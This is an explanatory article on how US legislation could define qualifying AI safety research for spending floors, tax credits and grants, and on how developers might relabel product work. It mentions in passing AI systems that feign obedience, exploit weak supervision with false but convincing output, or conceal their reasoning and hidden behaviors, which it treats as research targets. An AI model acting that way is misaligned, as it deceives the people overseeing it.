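# Defining AI safety research in law

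## Why a law would need to define AI safety research

AI safety research aims to make artificial intelligence systems less likely to cause harm. The harm may come from people who misuse a system, from ordinary malfunction, or from a system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") systems do some of this research, as do universities, nonprofit institutes and government laboratories. Several proposals would have governments require companies to do such research, subsidize it through the tax code or fund it with grants. Any such law needs a rule for deciding which work counts. That rule is difficult to write because the people, computers and methods that make an AI system safer often also make it more powerful.

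Capability work, the counterpart of safety research, is research or engineering that makes an AI system able to do more, or do it better, whatever the use. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, describes capability research as training stronger models and trying out better methods, and safety research as lowering the chance that those models do harm.

Some work is clearly capability research, such as training a model on more computer code so that it can write longer programs. A team is clearly doing safety research when it traces a model's internal computation to find out whether the reasons the model gives for an answer are the ones that produced it. This kind of safety research is called interpretability.

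Preference training is both safety work and product development. The developer collects several answers to the same question, asks people or another AI model which is better, and adjusts the model to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the raters prefer a refusal when someone asks how to make a nerve agent, the model learns to refuse. If they prefer clear and complete answers to questions about tax returns, the model becomes a better product. The developer gets both results from the same training run and the same staff, and its accounts do not list the spending on each separately.

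Even work that a developer does purely for safety can make its models more capable in general, an effect called capability spillover. A method for catching a model's mistakes, for instance, may also teach the developer how to train a model that makes fewer of them. Gan points out that outsiders can detect and count computing hardware, and that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. Telling safety research from capability research is harder. A regulator could therefore know how much computing a company did without knowing which kind of research it was for.

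### Three legal uses and the cost of getting each wrong

Legislators could put a definition of safety research to three uses, and a badly drawn definition does different damage in each.

A safety research floor is a rule requiring a developer to spend at least a set share of its research money or compute (the processing power of its chips) on qualifying safety research, meaning work that meets the legal definition. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes one minimum percentage of compute for safety research and another for serving outside customers, leaving the rest free for capability work. Companies have also made similar promises voluntarily. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to safety research.

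If the definition behind a floor is too broad, the developer meets the floor with ordinary product work. This costs the public nothing but brings it no benefit, and the developer's compliance report shows a high figure for safety spending that may discourage anyone from asking for more. If the definition is too narrow, the floor can do harm. Suppose the statute counts interpretability but not research on monitoring AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks without constant supervision. A developer short of its quota would then have a reason to move researchers from monitoring to interpretability, even if its own safety staff thought monitoring was more urgent.

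A tax credit lets a developer subtract part of its qualifying spending from its tax bill, so the treasury bears the cost of a broad definition. At an illustrative rate of 20 percent, a company that claims $700 million of product work as safety research receives $140 million for work it would have done anyway. The loss grows with the industry's research budgets unless the legislature caps the credit. A narrow definition does less damage than it would under a floor, because the company can still do the excluded work at full price.

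The third use is a grant condition, which limits what the recipient of public research money may do with it. Grant budgets are usually fixed, so money spent on capability work is not available for safety projects. Narrow wording does the most harm here, because a university group with an idea outside the named fields may have no other source of money and drop it, whereas a company can pay for excluded work from its revenue. However, a funder reads the proposal before it pays, and can decline to renew the grant.

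These differences suggest that one definition will not work equally well for all three uses. Under a floor or a credit, a profitable company gains by stretching the term, and the authorities typically find out after the money is spent. A grant program can use looser wording because a person reviews each project in advance.

### A worked example of relabeling

Relabeling means classifying work as safety research to get legal credit for it, without changing the work. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on research, including $300 million on dedicated safety teams. If a law requires at least 10 percent of research spending to go to safety research, the developer must show $1 billion of qualifying work, which is $700 million more than it spends on those teams.

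The developer also spends at least $700 million a year on preference training, which it has so far booked as product development. If the statute counts any work that makes a model's behavior safer as safety research, the developer can comply in full by reclassifying $700 million of that training.

| | Before the floor | Compliance by relabeling | Compliance by new research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated safety teams | $300 million | $300 million | $1 billion |
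| Preference training counted as safety | $0 | $700 million | $0 |
| Qualifying total | $300 million | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Share of the $10 billion budget | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Change in the work itself | – | None | $700 million moves into safety research |

The company can do this without lying. Preference training does teach models to refuse dangerous requests, so an honest accountant could defend the entry. A legislature might decide that such training deserves credit. But if the purpose of the floor was to bring about safety research that would not otherwise happen, the floor has failed.

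Gan's model gives a way to see what is missing. It divides a company's compute into a share *x* for capability research, a share *s* for safety research and a share *i* for serving customers:

*x* + *s* + *i* = 1

Because the shares add up to one, a real increase in *s* must reduce *x* or *i*, so either capability research slows down or customers get less. Relabeling raises the *s* that the company reports but leaves all three real shares unchanged. In Gan's main scenario, moving compute from customers to safety research early lowers the probability of a catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. Those figures depend on risk judgments fed into the model and are not estimates. The probability falls because safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that makes later systems less dangerous, and relabeling adds nothing to that stock.

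Gan also finds that, within the rules and technologies the model covers, a regulator loses little by committing to a fixed share before anyone knows how well safety research works, except when safety work also advances capability. This spillover changes how much the regulator gives up by requiring a given share, so it can no longer tell in advance which shares would require giving up too much. This is a problem for a floor written into a statute, because a broad definition would include preference training and similar work that also advances capability.

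If the developer complies with new money instead of moving $700 million within its budget, it must add about $778 million, because the addition also increases the total used to calculate the 10 percent. Safety research would then be $1.078 billion out of $10.778 billion. The developer could also comply by reclassifying other research. Its existing $300 million would satisfy a 10 percent floor on a research budget of $3 billion, so it could move $7 billion of its research into a category such as "product engineering" and leave its safety figures unchanged. A law that sets a floor therefore needs to define research as well as safety research.

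### The call for one-third of research budgets

The best-known proposal for a share is much higher than 10 percent. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to allocate at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets to "ensuring safety and ethical use". Its 24 signatories included several of the most cited scientists in the field. The paper was an appeal, not a draft statute, but legislators looking for a number are likely to start from one-third, so it matters what that third would cover.

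In the 2023 preprint the call follows a list of six research problems:

- oversight and honesty, since more capable systems can better exploit weak supervision, for example with false but convincing output;
- robustness, since AI systems behave unpredictably in new situations;
- interpretability and transparency;
- inclusive AI development, which covers the reduction of bias and the values of the many populations that AI will affect;
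- risk evaluations, to detect hazardous capabilities earlier;
- emerging challenges, meaning failures known so far only from theory, such as a system that learns to feign obedience.

The sentence about money, however, refers to safety and ethical use in general rather than to this list, so a company could read it to include content moderation, bias testing and perhaps legal compliance. Preference training would easily qualify, because Bengio and colleagues introduce the six problems as challenges in creating AI "with safe and ethical objectives", which fairly describes the aim of preference training.

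The same passage suggests a stricter criterion. According to the preprint, some of the six problems are unlikely to go away simply because AI systems become more capable. A drafter could therefore count research as safety research only if it addresses a problem that capability work would leave unsolved. This would exclude parts of robustness research, because customers also want predictable products and developers have a commercial reason to provide them. The preprint does not sort the six problems by this test.

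In the revised version that *Science* published in May 2024, Bengio and colleagues tied the one-third directly to "the above R&D challenges", now nine named areas. This is considerably closer to a definition, because a reader can check whether a project belongs to any of the nine. But the revised sentence also keeps safety and ethical use as a further purpose for the money. A legislature that copied the wording would have to decide whether this addition stands on its own. If it does, the nine areas are only examples, and the developer in the worked example can still count its preference training as safety and ethical use.

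There is a good case for leaving the wording open. In 2023 nobody could say which fields would matter most, and the item on emerging challenges concerns failures that researchers had not yet observed in practice. A closed list would have excluded work on the next such failure until someone amended it. Broad wording suits an appeal to the conscience of companies and funders, but it suits a legal duty much less, because the party that has to pay for the duty is also the first to interpret it.

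The 2024 version adds an estimate that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety. Publications are a poor proxy for spending, and companies leave much of their work unpublished. But if spending were near that range, a one-third share would require an 11- to 33-fold increase. The developer with the $10 billion budget would have to spend $3.33 billion on safety research, up from $300 million at the top of the range. It seems doubtful that a company could hire enough safety researchers to close such a gap within a few years. A developer would rely more on reclassifying other work to meet a higher required share, so the definition would need to be harder to exploit.

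### The state of the law in December 2026

A search of US federal and Californian sources to December 2026 found no law in force that defines qualifying safety research for a floor or a tax credit. Other countries' statutes and tax codes may contain such a definition.

There was little federal AI law to search. Congress had not passed a federal AI law by mid-October, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list from August, includes only one enacted statute, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images published without the subject's consent. State laws on frontier AI center on the safety frameworks that developers must publish, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, and do not regulate developers' research budgets.

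The proposal closest to a floor comes from California. State senator Josh Becker's Frontier AI Safety Act would require major developers to dedicate a percentage of their research to safety, report the investment publicly and undergo independent verification, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026). KALW's October report gives neither the percentage nor a definition of safety research. The verification requirement makes a definition more important, because without one an auditor could confirm that a developer spent the money but would have no standard for judging whether it went to safety research. Becker also convened a two-day forum with AI experts on what safety research is under way and what gaps remain, both of which a drafter would need to know.

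Governor Gavin Newsom's recommendations of November 18 cover independent testing, incident reports, emergency shutdowns and limits on AI systems that design their own successors, according to a summary by Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The summary lists no research quota.

Anthropic's framework for national legislation would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research spending exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts's *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A statute with that threshold would have to define AI research. A law that set a minimum share of AI research spending for safety would need the same definition, along with one for safety research, though the Baker Botts summary mentions no such minimum in Anthropic's framework.

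### The main approaches

A list definition names eligible research fields, such as interpretability or robustness, and counts the work within them. A purpose test depends on what the developer intended the work to achieve, and the US research tax credit combines such a test with requirements on method. A definition by spending category assigns each cost to a class in the accounts, as the Defense Department does with its research budget and health insurers do under a rule on how they spend premiums. An effect test depends on what the work changed, so someone must be able to measure both safety and capability. In expert review, qualified people decide project by project. Legislators can also regulate results by setting safety requirements for the AI system itself and letting the developer decide what research is needed to meet them.

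## Definition by a list of research fields

Under a list definition, any project within a named field qualifies, whatever the developer's reasons for doing the work and whatever comes of it.

The case for a list is mainly practical, because a developer that must meet a safety research floor needs to know in advance which teams to hire. If the statute lists interpretability, the developer can hire ten interpretability researchers in January and be confident that their salaries will count toward the floor in December. If the definition depends on motives or results instead, the developer may not know whether the salaries count until an auditor has reviewed the finished work.

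A list of fields also makes the auditor's job easier, because it involves comparing a project's plan, code and staff with the named field, not working out what the managers who approved it hoped to achieve. If a developer lists a sales tool as interpretability research, the auditor can usually tell from the records what the team built, whereas a false claim about intentions is harder to disprove.

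With a list, legislators can see which fields they are funding, ask what each one costs, remove those they do not want to pay for, and direct money to work that companies neglect. A short list is also hard to exploit. If the law in the earlier example had named only interpretability, the developer with the $10 billion research budget could not have counted its $700 million of preference training as safety research.

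### The tax credit proposed by ARI

In March 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a federal tax credit based on a list of eight research fields. Axios reported that ARI would press Republicans to include it in the budget reconciliation package, at a time when they had almost no interest in new AI regulation. ARI's two-page memo, *AI Security Tax Incentive*, gives OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge as an example of the problem the credit is meant to address. Less than a year after the pledge, OpenAI had disbanded the team that was to use the compute.

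The memo sets these terms:

- A developer receives a credit of 25 percent of its qualifying investment in AI security research and responsible development.
- That investment must exceed what the developer spent on AI security research the year before.
- The developer must publish its findings, with redactions where security requires them.
- It must also maintain a public Responsible Scaling Policy, a document that sets out how it assesses and manages the risks of its models. The memo lists seven required elements, including incident response procedures and human oversight.
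- The credit expires after ten years. ARI chose this period to let companies plan their investments and to prompt a review in light of new technology.
- The Treasury Department and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) administer the credit. They may consult other agencies on definitions and eligibility, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Federal Trade Commission.

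The power to set definitions matters a good deal because the memo describes each field in a single phrase. The table condenses those phrases. Its right-hand column, which is not part of the proposal, gives examples of ordinary product work that a company could plausibly fit under the same words.

| Field | What it covers in ARI's memo | Product work that could also fit |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance | Oversight frameworks and risk management practices | Compliance software for business customers |
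| AI security | Protection against adversarial attacks and unauthorized access | Defending customer accounts against theft |
| AI safety | Robustness and fail-safe mechanisms | Reducing errors in a coding assistant |
| Bias and fairness | Identifying and mitigating discriminatory outcomes | Making speech recognition work for more accents |
| AI alignment | Ensuring that AI systems align with human values | Preference training for more helpful answers |
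| Transparency | Interpretability and explainability | A feature that gives reasons for a recommendation |
| Data privacy | Privacy-preserving methods | Tools for meeting existing privacy law |
| Human-AI collaboration | Effective ways for people and AI to interact | Redesigning a chat interface |

The last field is the broadest, since nearly all product design aims at effective interaction between people and software. Preference training fits best under alignment. If the developer from the earlier example claimed the credit only for its dedicated safety teams, it would receive 25 percent of $300 million, or $75 million, provided that it had spent less the year before. If it also claimed the $700 million spent on preference training, it would receive $250 million. So a list does not prevent relabeling if one of its fields is broad enough.

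ARI also published a longer explanation of the proposal, Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, which describes seven of the fields in the same words as the memo but changes the eighth. The memo's "bias and fairness" covers methods for finding and reducing discriminatory outcomes, whereas Haykel's "fairness" covers methods for ensuring that all users enjoy comparable benefits. A test of whether a hiring model rejects qualified women clearly falls under the memo's wording. Haykel's wording would also cover some capability work, which could be a large expense. For example, training a model to write better Swahili would qualify because it would give Swahili speakers more of the benefit that English speakers already have.

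Haykel also asks for a "Preparedness Framework" where the memo asks for a Responsible Scaling Policy. He adds a requirement for if-then statements on what the developer will do if a model crosses a dangerous capability threshold. He does not mention the ten-year limit.

### What the credit would pay

Haykel gives a worked example that needs correcting. A fictional developer called Matrix has $1 billion of income before taxes and $40 million of qualifying investment. Applying the 25 percent rate gives $10 million, which Haykel describes as the part of Matrix's income that becomes tax-exempt. But exempting $10 million of income from tax is worth much less than a $10 million credit. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent, the figures are:

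| | No incentive | $10 million exempt | $10 million credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxable income | $1 billion | $990 million | $1 billion |
| Tax at 21% | $210 million | $207.9 million | $210 million |
| Credit | – | – | $10 million |
| Tax due | $210 million | $207.9 million | $200 million |
| Saving | – | $2.1 million | $10 million |
| Saving as a share of the $40 million | – | 5.25% | 25% |

Both documents call the incentive a 25 percent tax credit, so the $10 million saving is probably what ARI intends. Haykel offers the exemption as one example of how to deliver the incentive. Legislators would have to choose between the two, because the exemption is worth only about a fifth as much as the credit. A developer with no taxable profit would receive nothing that year under either method, so Haykel suggests that the credit could be refundable, transferable or tradeable for companies operating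 at a loss.

The example also applies the 25 percent credit to the whole $40 million, although ARI requires spending to exceed the previous year's. If Matrix had spent $39 million the year before, it would receive $10 million for adding $1 million of research. Haykel says the requirement ensures that the credit pays for new investment instead of subsidizing what companies already do, but in this case nearly all of the money would go to existing work. If the credit applied only to the increase, Matrix would receive $250,000. That would cost the treasury far less per dollar of new research, but it might be too little to change a large company's plans.

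Either way, the law should require the company to classify both years' work the same way. Otherwise the company could meet the requirement to spend more just by relabeling work.

ARI's best protection against relabeling is probably the duty to publish. A developer that claims the credit for its preference training must publish what it learned, but it would rather hide from competitors any methods that improve its products. For some product work, secrecy will be worth more than the credit. Haykel adds that publication would let outsiders judge whether the credit is promoting meaningful research. However, a company could publish a general account of its training and redact the details on security grounds. Haykel leaves the standard for an acceptable publication to the authorities that run the credit, so the strength of this protection would depend largely on how demanding they made it.

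### Definitions of a property and definitions of an activity

Longer definitions might make loosely named fields clearer. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June 2026 discussion draft by U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, defines "AI interpretability" as the degree to which humans can accurately understand, explain and evaluate how a model processes information and produces its outputs. This includes the extent to which they can find the causes of harmful or deceptive behavior. The draft defines "adversarial robustness" as the degree to which a model can withstand the exploitation of a vulnerability while maintaining its integrity, reliability, security and privacy.

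Both definitions describe a property of a model rather than anything a researcher does. This suited the draft, which used the terms to set tasks for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within NIST. The drafter of a tax credit or a floor needs to specify which work on the property counts, and could do this in at least three ways.

- "Research that increases interpretability" would exclude a team that tried a promising method for a year and failed. It could include replacing a large model with a small one, since people can understand small models more easily.
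- "Research intended to increase interpretability" would include the failed attempt, but the auditor would have to judge the developer's intentions.
- "Developing and testing methods to explain a model's internal computation" describes an activity, which the auditor can check against project records.

The first wording is an effect test and the second is a purpose test, so a drafter who starts from a property can face the difficulties that a list was meant to avoid. Only the third wording keeps the advantages of a list, but a narrow description of the activity may leave out a new method that serves the same goal.

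Two Senate texts come closer to naming activities. A proposal printed in the Congressional Record (2025) would direct the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency to identify research on several kinds of method, including ways to analyze a model's internals and to detect hidden behaviors. The U.S. Senate's *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* (2025), which Senators Maggie Hassan and Jim Banks introduced that December, defines interpretability and adversarial robustness as matters of degree, much as the House draft does, but also creates prize competitions for each. Interpretability entries can be frameworks, interpretable models or basic research, and robustness entries can be frameworks, models or red-teaming, which means simulating attacks on a system to find its flaws.

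The robustness prize is for "capable" AI models designed to withstand attack in at least one high-risk application. A team could therefore spend much of its effort making the model more capable and call it robustness work. In a prize competition this is a minor problem, because judges compare the entries and must consider how far each one advances general principles and reduces the risk of attacks. The bill also authorizes only $10 million over five fiscal years. Under a tax credit with the same wording, a company would first decide for itself whether its work qualified, and the cost would have no such limit.

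The sponsors split their draft into separate bills, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), and H.R. 9363 took up CAISI. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated June 22, drops both House definitions. It mentions robustness and interpretability only as examples of areas in which NIST's laboratories should develop voluntary standards, with the center's support. The committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In the same session, it adopted a change by Representative Valerie Foushee. Her change, in the House Science Committee's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), adds testing and evaluation "to advance the explainability and interpretability" of the AI systems that the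 bill covers, but it does not define interpretability.

Undefined terms do little harm in H.R. 9363, because the bill gives the center's director no regulatory authority and gives no company a tax break for work that counts as "robustness". A legislature that copied the bill's wording into a tax law would make companies' taxes depend on a loose term. These texts remain proposals. Saxena found that, as of September 17, none of the bills from the package had reached the House floor.

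Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *American Leadership in AI Act* (H.R. 8516) with Obernolte in the U.S. House of Representatives on April 27, 2026. Its provisions on CAISI refer repeatedly to reliability, robustness, resilience, security and safety, but the definitions for that part of the bill don't include these terms. The bill instead allows the center to conduct research toward common definitions of them and ways of measuring them that work across many sectors. The sponsors evidently did not consider the meaning of the terms settled.

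The same part of the bill does define red-teaming, as structured testing in a controlled environment that uses adversarial methods to find flaws and vulnerabilities. An auditor could use this definition to check a company's claim to have done such testing, because the company should have a test plan, a record of the attacks it tried and a list of the flaws it found. But the definition doesn't cover why the flaws are to be fixed, and companies also red-team their products to avoid embarrassment and lost sales.

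### Borrowing a list from researchers

Legislators do not have to invent a list, because researchers have drawn up several. One of the broadest came out of a conference in Singapore in April 2025, which more than 100 people from 11 countries attended. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, sort technical safety research into three areas:

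- risk assessment, which includes audit techniques, tests for dangerous capabilities and research on the risk of losing control of a system;
- development, which covers specifying what a system should do, building it to that specification and verifying the result;
- control, which covers monitoring systems after deployment, intervening when something goes wrong and helping society adapt.

ARI's memo appeared only two months earlier, but its list differs considerably. It has no field for tests of dangerous capabilities or for monitoring deployed systems. The Treasury could perhaps count the tests as "risk management practices" and the monitoring as "fail-safe mechanisms", but a developer planning its budget would have to wait for that decision. ARI also includes work on governance frameworks, while Song and colleagues exclude AI policy research, so a think tank's study of licensing rules might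 qualify under ARI's list but not under the Singapore one.

Song and colleagues describe their subject as research on making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". A statute could usefully apply this condition to every field in the list, which would exclude work that only adds capability. Preference training would probably still qualify, because the word "merely" allows work that makes a model both more trustworthy and more powerful.

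The Singapore areas also overlap. An external filter that blocks questions about biological weapons can belong to either of two areas, depending on whether the filter counts as part of the AI system. This does not matter if every area qualifies for the same benefit, but if a law set a higher credit for one area or a separate minimum for each, a developer could choose the more profitable classification.

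A more serious difficulty for drafters is that experts define the terms differently. Song and colleagues found "non-equivalent definitions and classification schemes" in the work they drew on, and they do not claim that their own glossary is better. A statute that relied on the profession's understanding of "alignment research" would invite disputes. Legislators who borrow a list should name the document and edition, and adopt its definitions as well as its headings.

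The Singapore document also offers some support for ARI's publication duty. Song and colleagues write that certain safety advances, such as verification mechanisms and risk evaluations, give a company little competitive edge, so rivals can share them much as Boeing and Airbus share aviation safety information. A developer would lose little by publishing such work, but it might give up a tax credit to keep a valuable training method secret.

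### Testing whether people apply a list consistently

Research organizations already sort published papers into safety fields. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has done so for AI companies, and the Emerging Technology Observatory publishes counts of safety research. Any such count depends on where the sorter draws the boundary of safety research, including the estimate by Bengio and colleagues that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety. Budgets are harder to sort than papers because a paper's abstract states its subject, while one line in a company's accounts may cover a team that worked on four projects.

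A legislature could try out a list before enacting it. Suppose two auditors independently classify the same 100 project descriptions as qualifying or not, and agree on 85. This sounds good, but some of the agreement is chance. If each auditor accepts 70 percent of the projects, two people choosing at random at that rate would agree on 58 percent of them:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

A standard measure called Cohen's kappa shows how much of the remaining room for agreement the auditors filled:

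(0.85 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.64

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. How much agreement is enough depends on the use. A kappa of 0.64 could be enough for a grant program, since reviewers can discuss the doubtful cases before awarding money. Under a tax credit, eligibility for 15 of the 100 projects would depend on which auditor the company got. The legislature could then look at the projects on which the auditors disagreed and rewrite the fields that caused the disagreement. A high kappa would not prove that the list covers the right work, since two auditors can agree that preference training is alignment research.

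### Exclusions for product work

Some object that field names cover product work, and the usual reply is to write exclusions. H.R. 8516, for example, excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors and map navigation, from its definition of an AI system. A list of safety fields could have a similar clause.

A clause that excludes the cost of training a model for release, but counts the cost of studying it, would be better than one that excludes all work on models that the developer sells. The broader clause would remove the $700 million of preference training from the earlier example and return the company's qualifying total to $300 million. But it would also exclude interpretability research on the models that millions of people use, which may be the most valuable kind.

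A determined company could also get around this by running its preference training on a prototype, calling the run an experiment, and then using the same method on the product. It would be a mistake for the drafter to respond by excluding any research whose results the developer puts into a product within, say, two years, because that would penalize safety research for succeeding. If a team invented a better way to detect deception in a model, the public would want the company to put it into the product at once.

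Exclusions therefore work best for costs that a company can identify from its own records, such as the final training run of a released model. They work less well for methods that a company develops in one place and uses in another. Rules for such methods have to depend on the purpose of the research, as the existing research tax credit does in part, or on its results.

### Keeping the list up to date

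The other main objection is that lists become outdated, and H.R. 9363 shows how soon one can need additions. According to the House Science Committee, members amended the substitute text to cover standards for agentic AI (systems that act with some independence) and trends in autonomous AI research and development. Neither subject appeared in the text three days earlier or in ARI's 2025 list.

Names change too. CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute under the Biden administration, as Roll Call notes, and H.R. 9363 would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. ARI presents robustness and alignment as parts of "AI security research", although many researchers would call both safety. If a statute relies on labels that officials and researchers later abandon, companies and auditors may disagree about what it covers even when the research has not changed.

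Periodic revision is the natural remedy, and the proposals contain several models for it. H.R. 9363 requires the center's director to publish a definition of "covered artificial intelligence system" within 180 days and update it when the director thinks fit. H.R. 8516 uses a list of critical technologies that the National Science and Technology Council maintains, and lets the director of NIST choose the relevant part of it for work on technical standards. ARI's plan combines definitions from the Treasury with a ten-year expiry date.

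Ten years is too long to wait for a review in a field where members of Congress added two subjects in three days. Letting the director decide when to revise the list is faster, but it gives companies no date to plan around and does not oblige the director to act. An annual review on a published timetable, with an agency making the changes, would be better, although it gives officials considerable power over who receives public money.

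Revision also weakens a list's main attraction, its predictability. A developer that hired a team because the team's field qualified would not want that field removed the next year. An agency could reduce this problem by letting new fields count immediately and removing old ones only after two or three years' notice. That is fair to companies, but it makes the list grow more easily than it shrinks. Companies would also have a financial reason to lobby for fields in which they already spend heavily, and few people outside the industry would have the knowledge or the motive to object. The agency should therefore have to explain, for each field it adds, why companies would not pay for the work themselves.

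## Definition by purpose and method: the research tax credit

To decide whether work qualifies for the US research tax credit, the tax authorities look at why and how a company did it, rather than checking a list of eligible fields. The company must have set out to learn something it did not know and tested possible answers. Congress created the credit in 1981, narrowed the definition of research in 1986 and made the credit permanent in 2015, so the IRS and the courts have had decades to find the definition's weak points.

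A definition of this kind stays current longer than a list. If a team in 2030 tries a way of detecting deception that nobody had thought of in 2026, its work can qualify without an amendment. Failed work can also qualify, because the Treasury regulation (eCFR, *Qualified research for expenditures paid or incurred in taxable years*) does not require a company to succeed in developing anything. This matters for safety research, much of which concerns problems that nobody yet knows how to solve.

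### A safety credit on the orphan drug model

In *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 article in the SMU Law Review, University of Alabama law professors Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose using the tax code to pay for AI safety. They estimate that AI companies spend tens or even hundreds of dollars on capability for every dollar they spend on safety. The companies keep the rewards of powerful AI, while the public bears the gravest risks. The article proposes a credit for AI safety research, tax incentives for customers who buy secure AI products, and public safety programs funded by recapturing tax benefits from unsafe developers. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue that tax incentives can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable, which would answer the objection that regulation lets China take the lead.

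Eyal and Arbel's 2025 draft, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, proposed reworking existing research tax credits to encourage AI safety work. According to Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron who reviewed the draft, it would have tied the incentives to verifiable spending on alignment research, adversarial testing, interpretability and training staff in secure design. The draft recommended starting with broad but verifiable categories and refining them later, on the grounds that waiting for perfect measures would favor capability work. However, categories that broad could also cover preference training, even if the spending is verifiable.

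The research tax credit is modeled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which subsidized the development of drugs for rare diseases. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, points out that drug companies already had plenty of money. The orphan drug credit changed where they spent the next dollar, and hundreds of orphan drugs won approval in the following decades. He sees the same problem in how AI companies spend their resources, and says that OpenAI left its safety team with only 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute after promising 20 percent.

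The comparison is less useful as a guide to drafting, because AI safety has no number comparable to the one that defines a rare disease. US law generally treats a disease as rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 people in the country, and officials can check this against medical statistics before a company claims the credit.

Arbel calls the difficulty of telling safety research from capability work the most serious objection to such subsidies. He and Eyal-Cohen answer it partly with audits and attestation, in which someone formally vouches for a claim. He also argues that an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy into capability work would make no economic sense, because companies already have every reason to invest in capability, especially if exposure would damage their reputation.

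That is a reasonable answer to the fear that a company will take the credit and secretly spend it on capability. It does not address relabeling, which requires no scheme and diverts no money. At a 20 percent rate, a dollar of new safety research costs the company 80 cents after the credit, while a dollar of existing work that it relabels earns 20 cents. Lowering the rate reduces the incentive to relabel, but also the incentive to do new research. Concern for its reputation will not deter a company much if an honest accountant could defend the claim. Preventing relabeling therefore depends mostly on the audits, and the auditors need a rule to apply.

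### The four tests in section 41

Section 41 of the tax code, the Internal Revenue Code's *Credit for increasing research activities*, provides such a rule for research in general. Work must pass four tests:

1. The spending must be of a kind that the tax code treats as research or experimental expenditure.
2. The company must be trying to discover technological information, which means that its experiments rely on the physical or biological sciences, engineering or computer science.
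3. The company must intend to use the information in a new or improved "business component", such as a product, a process or a piece of software that it sells or uses in its business.
4. Substantially all of the activities must be part of a process of experimentation that relates to the component's function, performance, reliability or quality.

The regulation uses uncertainty to link the purpose of the research to how the company conducts it. At the start, the information available to the company must leave open whether it can get the result, how to get it or what design would be appropriate. The company must then identify one or more alternatives for resolving that uncertainty and evaluate them, for example by simulation or systematic trial and error.

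Two examples in the regulation show that eligibility for the credit depends heavily on how a company does the work. In both, a company needs software to spread incoming requests across several web servers. The first company picks a standard method without testing any others, and gets no credit. The second company's work qualifies. It finds that existing algorithms cannot handle its heavy and unpredictable traffic, so it designs several new ones and tests them systematically.

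An interpretability team that compares three ways of detecting when a model conceals its reasoning would probably pass the experimentation test. So would a product team that compares three ways of training a model to write better sales emails. Research on style or taste does not count. The regulation gives the example of a manufacturer that surveys customers about which shade of green they prefer for a widget. The IRS could perhaps use this rule against a company that trained a model only to sound friendlier, but not against one that trained it to give more accurate answers.

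### The 80 percent rule and shrinking back

"Substantially all" means at least 80 percent of the company's research activities on a component, measured by cost or another reasonable basis that the company applies consistently. Once a project reaches 80 percent, the rest normally counts too. In the regulation's example, a carmaker redesigns a hood to save fuel, and 85 percent of the work consists of experiments. The other 15 percent also qualifies if it meets the test for the kind of spending and no exclusion applies.

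If a project fails the tests, the "shrinking-back rule" applies them to the most significant part of the product, then to smaller parts until one passes or none is left. The builder of a motorcycle engine might fail the tests for the whole engine but qualify for the credit on its new carburetor.

Suppose a developer spends 100 hours building a system to monitor AI agents, and 75 of those hours go into experiments. The system as a whole fails the credit's experimentation test. But one component, a detector for suspicious plans, took 50 hours, of which 45 were experimental.

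| | Total hours | Experimental hours | Experimental share | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system | 100 | 75 | 75% | 0 |
| Detector | 50 | 45 | 90% | 50 |
| Everything else | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0 |

The developer gets credit for 50 hours, including five that were not experimental. It loses the 30 experimental hours spent on the rest of the system, unless some smaller part of that work passes. If the developer had recorded five more of the 100 hours as experiments, the whole system would have reached 80 percent and all 100 hours would have counted. A company near the threshold therefore has a strong reason to look for a few more experimental hours in its records.

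A similar rule applies to wages. If an employee spends at least 80 percent of the year on qualified research, the company may count the whole salary. If an engineer spent 80 percent of her year on a project that was 80 percent experimental, her full salary would qualify even though experiments took up only 64 percent of her year (0.8 × 0.8).

A safety law that copied these rules would let some capability work qualify. If 80 percent of a project had to serve safety, a $100 million project could include $20 million of capability work and still earn the full credit. Counting only the share that serves safety would avoid this, but the company would have to track its work more closely.

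Shrinking back would help when a safety feature is a separate part of the product. For example, a filter that blocks dangerous questions before they reach a model could qualify by itself. The rule would not help much with preference training. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes the same internal parameters as training it to be more useful, so no smaller component contains only the safety part.

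### The fight over the discovery test

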